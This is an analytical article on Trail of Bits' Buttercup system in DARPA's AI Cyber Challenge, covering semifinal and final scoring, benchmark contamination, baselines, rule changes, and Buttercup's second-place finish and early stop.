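Buttercup scored the first point of the competition and was the first system to patch a flaw in Nginx. Trail of Bits also lists it as "first to patch 6 bugs overall" and first to discover three. Because the public leaderboard credited the first team to discover each flaw and the first to patch it, the quoted phrase probably means that Buttercup patched six particular flaws before any other system did, not that it was the first to reach six patches. Team Atlanta counts its own results this way, with five badges for first discoveries and one for a first patch.

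On either reading, Buttercup patched at least six flaws. It must also have discovered at least six, since a system could patch only flaws that it had already proved. If the likelier reading is right, Buttercup was first to patch 6 of the 15 flaws that any team patched, but first to discover only 3 of the 22 that any team found, so it was first to patch at least three flaws that another team had discovered first. Trail of Bits estimated that a patch was worth about three times as much as a discovery.

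The leaderboard did not show when a second or third team solved the same flaw, so the full totals for Buttercup and its rivals may be higher. Solving a flaw first earned no extra points, because speed was only a tie-breaker. Theori says its own system won the semifinal, with the most achievements and the widest range of weakness classes.

DARPA announced the seven finalists in alphabetical order, without scores or ranks. AIxCC's archive includes the scoring software for the final but no semifinal scores. AIxCC did publish a chart showing whether each finalist found or patched any flaws in each of eight weakness classes, four in C and four in Java. The chart doesn't include the number of flaws, so nobody can calculate a team's score from it. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws in four of the eight classes and patched flaws in two, which was enough to qualify.

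### Whether the models already knew the answers

In January 2024 Trail of Bits warned DARPA that the training data of commercial models almost certainly covered any well-documented flaw the organisers reused. It predicted that systems built on those models would score well and then perform poorly outside the competition. The firm also worried that teams would tune their systems to projects they knew in advance, and asked DARPA to keep at least 65% of them secret.

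The semifinal rules only partly addressed this. Team Atlanta lists the kernel, Jenkins and Nginx as projects that teams knew in advance, which leaves two of the five secret. Buttercup did best on Nginx, so preparation may have contributed to its result.

DARPA capped old flaws at just under a third of those the organisers planted, so up to 19 of the 59 could be old. The cap did not limit the share of old flaws among those the systems solved. The teams found 22 flaws, so at least 3 of those must have been new. They patched only 15, so in principle all 15 could have been old.

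Brown acknowledged to OpenSSF that the models were familiar with the target projects. That familiarity could help even with a new flaw. If an organiser created one by deleting a length check from an existing function, a model that had memorised the original could restore the check without analysing the problem. Memorisation would help much less with a flaw in a feature that the organisers had written themselves. It would also help less with discovery, because Buttercup relied on a fuzzer to find flaws and had to work through a harness that nobody had seen. The objection therefore applies mainly to patching, where Buttercup did best.

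Flaws that nobody planted are a better test, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, though it may have been trained on the surrounding code. In the 2025 final, all seven systems found at least one such flaw, and Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates on a slightly longer list, but that the projects did not consider some of them security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, expect their library to raise errors on malformed documents.

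### How hard the planted flaws were

The teams missed 37 of the semifinal's 59 flaws. Some systems failed before they could look for any, so the missed flaws were not necessarily hard to find. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug scored nothing on one or two projects because of build errors that it had not tested for.

Published baselines exist for the final but not for the semifinal. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34 of the final's 63 planted flaws, and the general coding agent Claude Code correctly patched 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. The organisers had deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find. They designed the challenges based on Wireshark, the proxy shadowsocks and the Linux service manager systemd mainly to test patching and the handling of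 duplicates.

The baselines had advantages that the competitors lacked. The coding agent started from correct crashing inputs, and the fuzzer ran only on harnesses that could reach a flaw. Claude Code's model also came out six months after the semifinal, so its result is weak evidence of what a general agent could have done in August 2024.

The finalists found 22 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Some of these flaws lay behind compressed data, URL encoding or a pattern that the input had to match, all of which defeat random mutation. This supports Buttercup's design, in which a fuzzer does most of the searching and a model helps it past such obstacles. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that pointed the systems to a recent code change, which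 often narrowed the search for the models.

### The rebuild and the new rules

Trail of Bits concluded from the semifinal that its overall approach was right but that Buttercup needed better testing and handling of Java. Other teams had trouble with Java too. Team Atlanta's system struggled with Tika, possibly because Tika also parses files embedded in other files.

Trail of Bits still rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch. It says it did so because it wanted more complex analysis, a system whose size and cost it could easily change between rounds, and much greater resistance to errors. The last two reasons followed from the new format. Buttercup 1.0 had to run in a series of four-hour rounds on three machines, whereas version 2.0 had to run for about 143 hours without help.

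DARPA changed much else for the final:

- Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model queries, and ran its system on its own cluster in Microsoft's cloud.
- The organisers dropped the Linux kernel, and all projects followed the layout of OSS-Fuzz.
- A discovery needed only a crashing input, and inputs that made a program hang or run out of memory also counted.
- Systems could earn points for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct, and for bundling the discovery, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw.
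- Teams could use their own trained models.
- Three unscored practice rounds came first.

A patch was worth up to 6 points, a discovery up to 2 and a judgement on a warning up to 1, and each lost up to half its value as time passed. A bundle could add up to 7 points if it was correct or subtract up to 7 if it was wrong. The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. The multiplier is 0.9999 at 90% accuracy, so a few errors barely reduce the score, but it falls to 0.87 at 40%.

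Buttercup 2.0 did best of all the systems in the first practice round, where it found and patched a flaw in both challenges using about $1,000 of its $30,000 budget. In the second round, the filename problem stopped it after 3 of 18 challenges. When Trail of Bits later reproduced that round, Buttercup succeeded on all of them. In the third round, it found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 challenges.

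### Second place in the final

Buttercup 2.0 came second in August 2025 and won $3 million. It scored 219.4 points, behind Team Atlanta with 392.8 and just ahead of Theori with 210.7. According to Trail of Bits (2025), it found 28 vulnerabilities across 20 weakness classes and patched 19.

Buttercup took second place over Theori because it was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that Theori had about 227 points before penalties and Buttercup 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points to errors and Buttercup only 0.6. All 19 of Buttercup's bundles were correct, and they earned 65 points, almost a third of its total. Its caution also limited it. It confirmed a static analyser's warning only when the warning matched a crash Buttercup had found, so it could never reject a false warning, and it judged only one of 13.

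Buttercup was also the only system to solve an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, thanks to careful engineering rather than a better language model. Plain fuzzing can find this flaw, but only in a build that uses the sanitizer for undefined behaviour instead of the usual AddressSanitizer.

Java remained a weakness for Buttercup, which earned 63.8 points on Java challenges, compared with 122.1 for Team Atlanta and 106.3 for Theori. Buttercup came second on C challenges, with 155.6 points.

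### Why Buttercup stopped scoring

The organisers released the final's challenges in seven phases. Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase, and so did its telemetry (the activity logs each system sent to the organisers) stop. Theori's telemetry stopped after the fourth. Missing logs don't prove that a system stopped working, because teams chose what to upload, but a score that levels off at the same time makes it likely. All but one of the Java flaws came in the first two phases, so an early stop would not explain Buttercup's weaker Java result.

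The study that reports this has authors from Team Atlanta, two other rival teams and Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so it is not independent. They argue that stability was decisive, which reflects well on Team Atlanta, whose system kept scoring throughout. However, the scores come from the organisers' own database, and the finalists reviewed the parts of the paper about their systems before it was submitted.

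According to the study's list, only 9 of the 63 planted flaws belonged to challenges released after phase three. If Buttercup had immediately found, patched and correctly bundled all nine, it would have gained roughly 120 points. Team Atlanta finished 173 points ahead, so the stop cannot account for the whole gap.

Buttercup spent $39,600 of its $135,000, or $181 per point, which Trail of Bits presents as evidence of efficiency. Team Atlanta spent $263 per point and Theori $151. Buttercup and Theori's system both stopped working early, which probably explains some of their low spending, since a stopped system sends no queries. It also earns no points, so a longer run could have raised or lowered the cost per point. The later C challenges had many flaws that a fuzzer could find cheaply, but most were in Wireshark, which is slow and expensive to build.

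### Comparing the two rounds

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. It also reports that they patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified" in the final, up from 25% in the semifinal, but both patching figures are shares of all planted flaws, found or not. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, then corrected the number to 63. The slides in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* still use the old total.

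| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

Most of the improvement was therefore in finding flaws. Once a team found a flaw, the chance that someone would patch it was already fairly high in 2024. Buttercup 2.0 by itself patched 19 of the 28 flaws it found, or 68%.

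Even the corrected figures do not measure how much the systems improved, because the final had larger budgets, newer models and no kernel, and no longer required systems to name the commit that introduced a flaw. The final also had only seven competitors instead of about forty, so fewer systems had a chance at each flaw, which makes the higher total more impressive.

### After the competition

Brown told OpenSSF in February 2026 that he had entered the competition half expecting it to rely too heavily on AI and fail. But the models did much better than he expected at the two jobs Buttercup gave them, writing seeds and patches. He calls the patcher the project's biggest success. He still has not changed his mind about dividing up the work.

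Trail of Bits has released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, and Brown said that $100 of model queries is enough to demonstrate it finding and patching a flaw. The firm is spending part of its prize on maintenance. Woeste's article lists what three other finalists have found in real software since the competition, including 62 vulnerabilities found by Fuzzing Brain, of which maintainers have confirmed 43. It gives no such figures for Buttercup.

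Buttercup's seed generator is available through OSS-CRS, a framework that began with Team Atlanta and lets people combine components from different systems. It is one of 39 entries in the framework's registry, which OpenSSF hosts. Buttercup's patcher is not listed, although Brown thinks highly of it. The registry also lists general coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI for both finding and fixing bugs. It does not compare how well the entries work, but users can now try a general agent for jobs that once needed a specially built system.

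Fixing flaws is still slower than finding them. When Woeste wrote, maintainers had patched 36 of Fuzzing Brain's 62 vulnerabilities. They had also fixed 9 of the 25 that Team Atlanta had found with OSS-CRS and were working on fixes for 8 more. Buttercup tries to produce a tested patch with each report, which would save maintainers some of that work, but they would still have to check that the patch is right.
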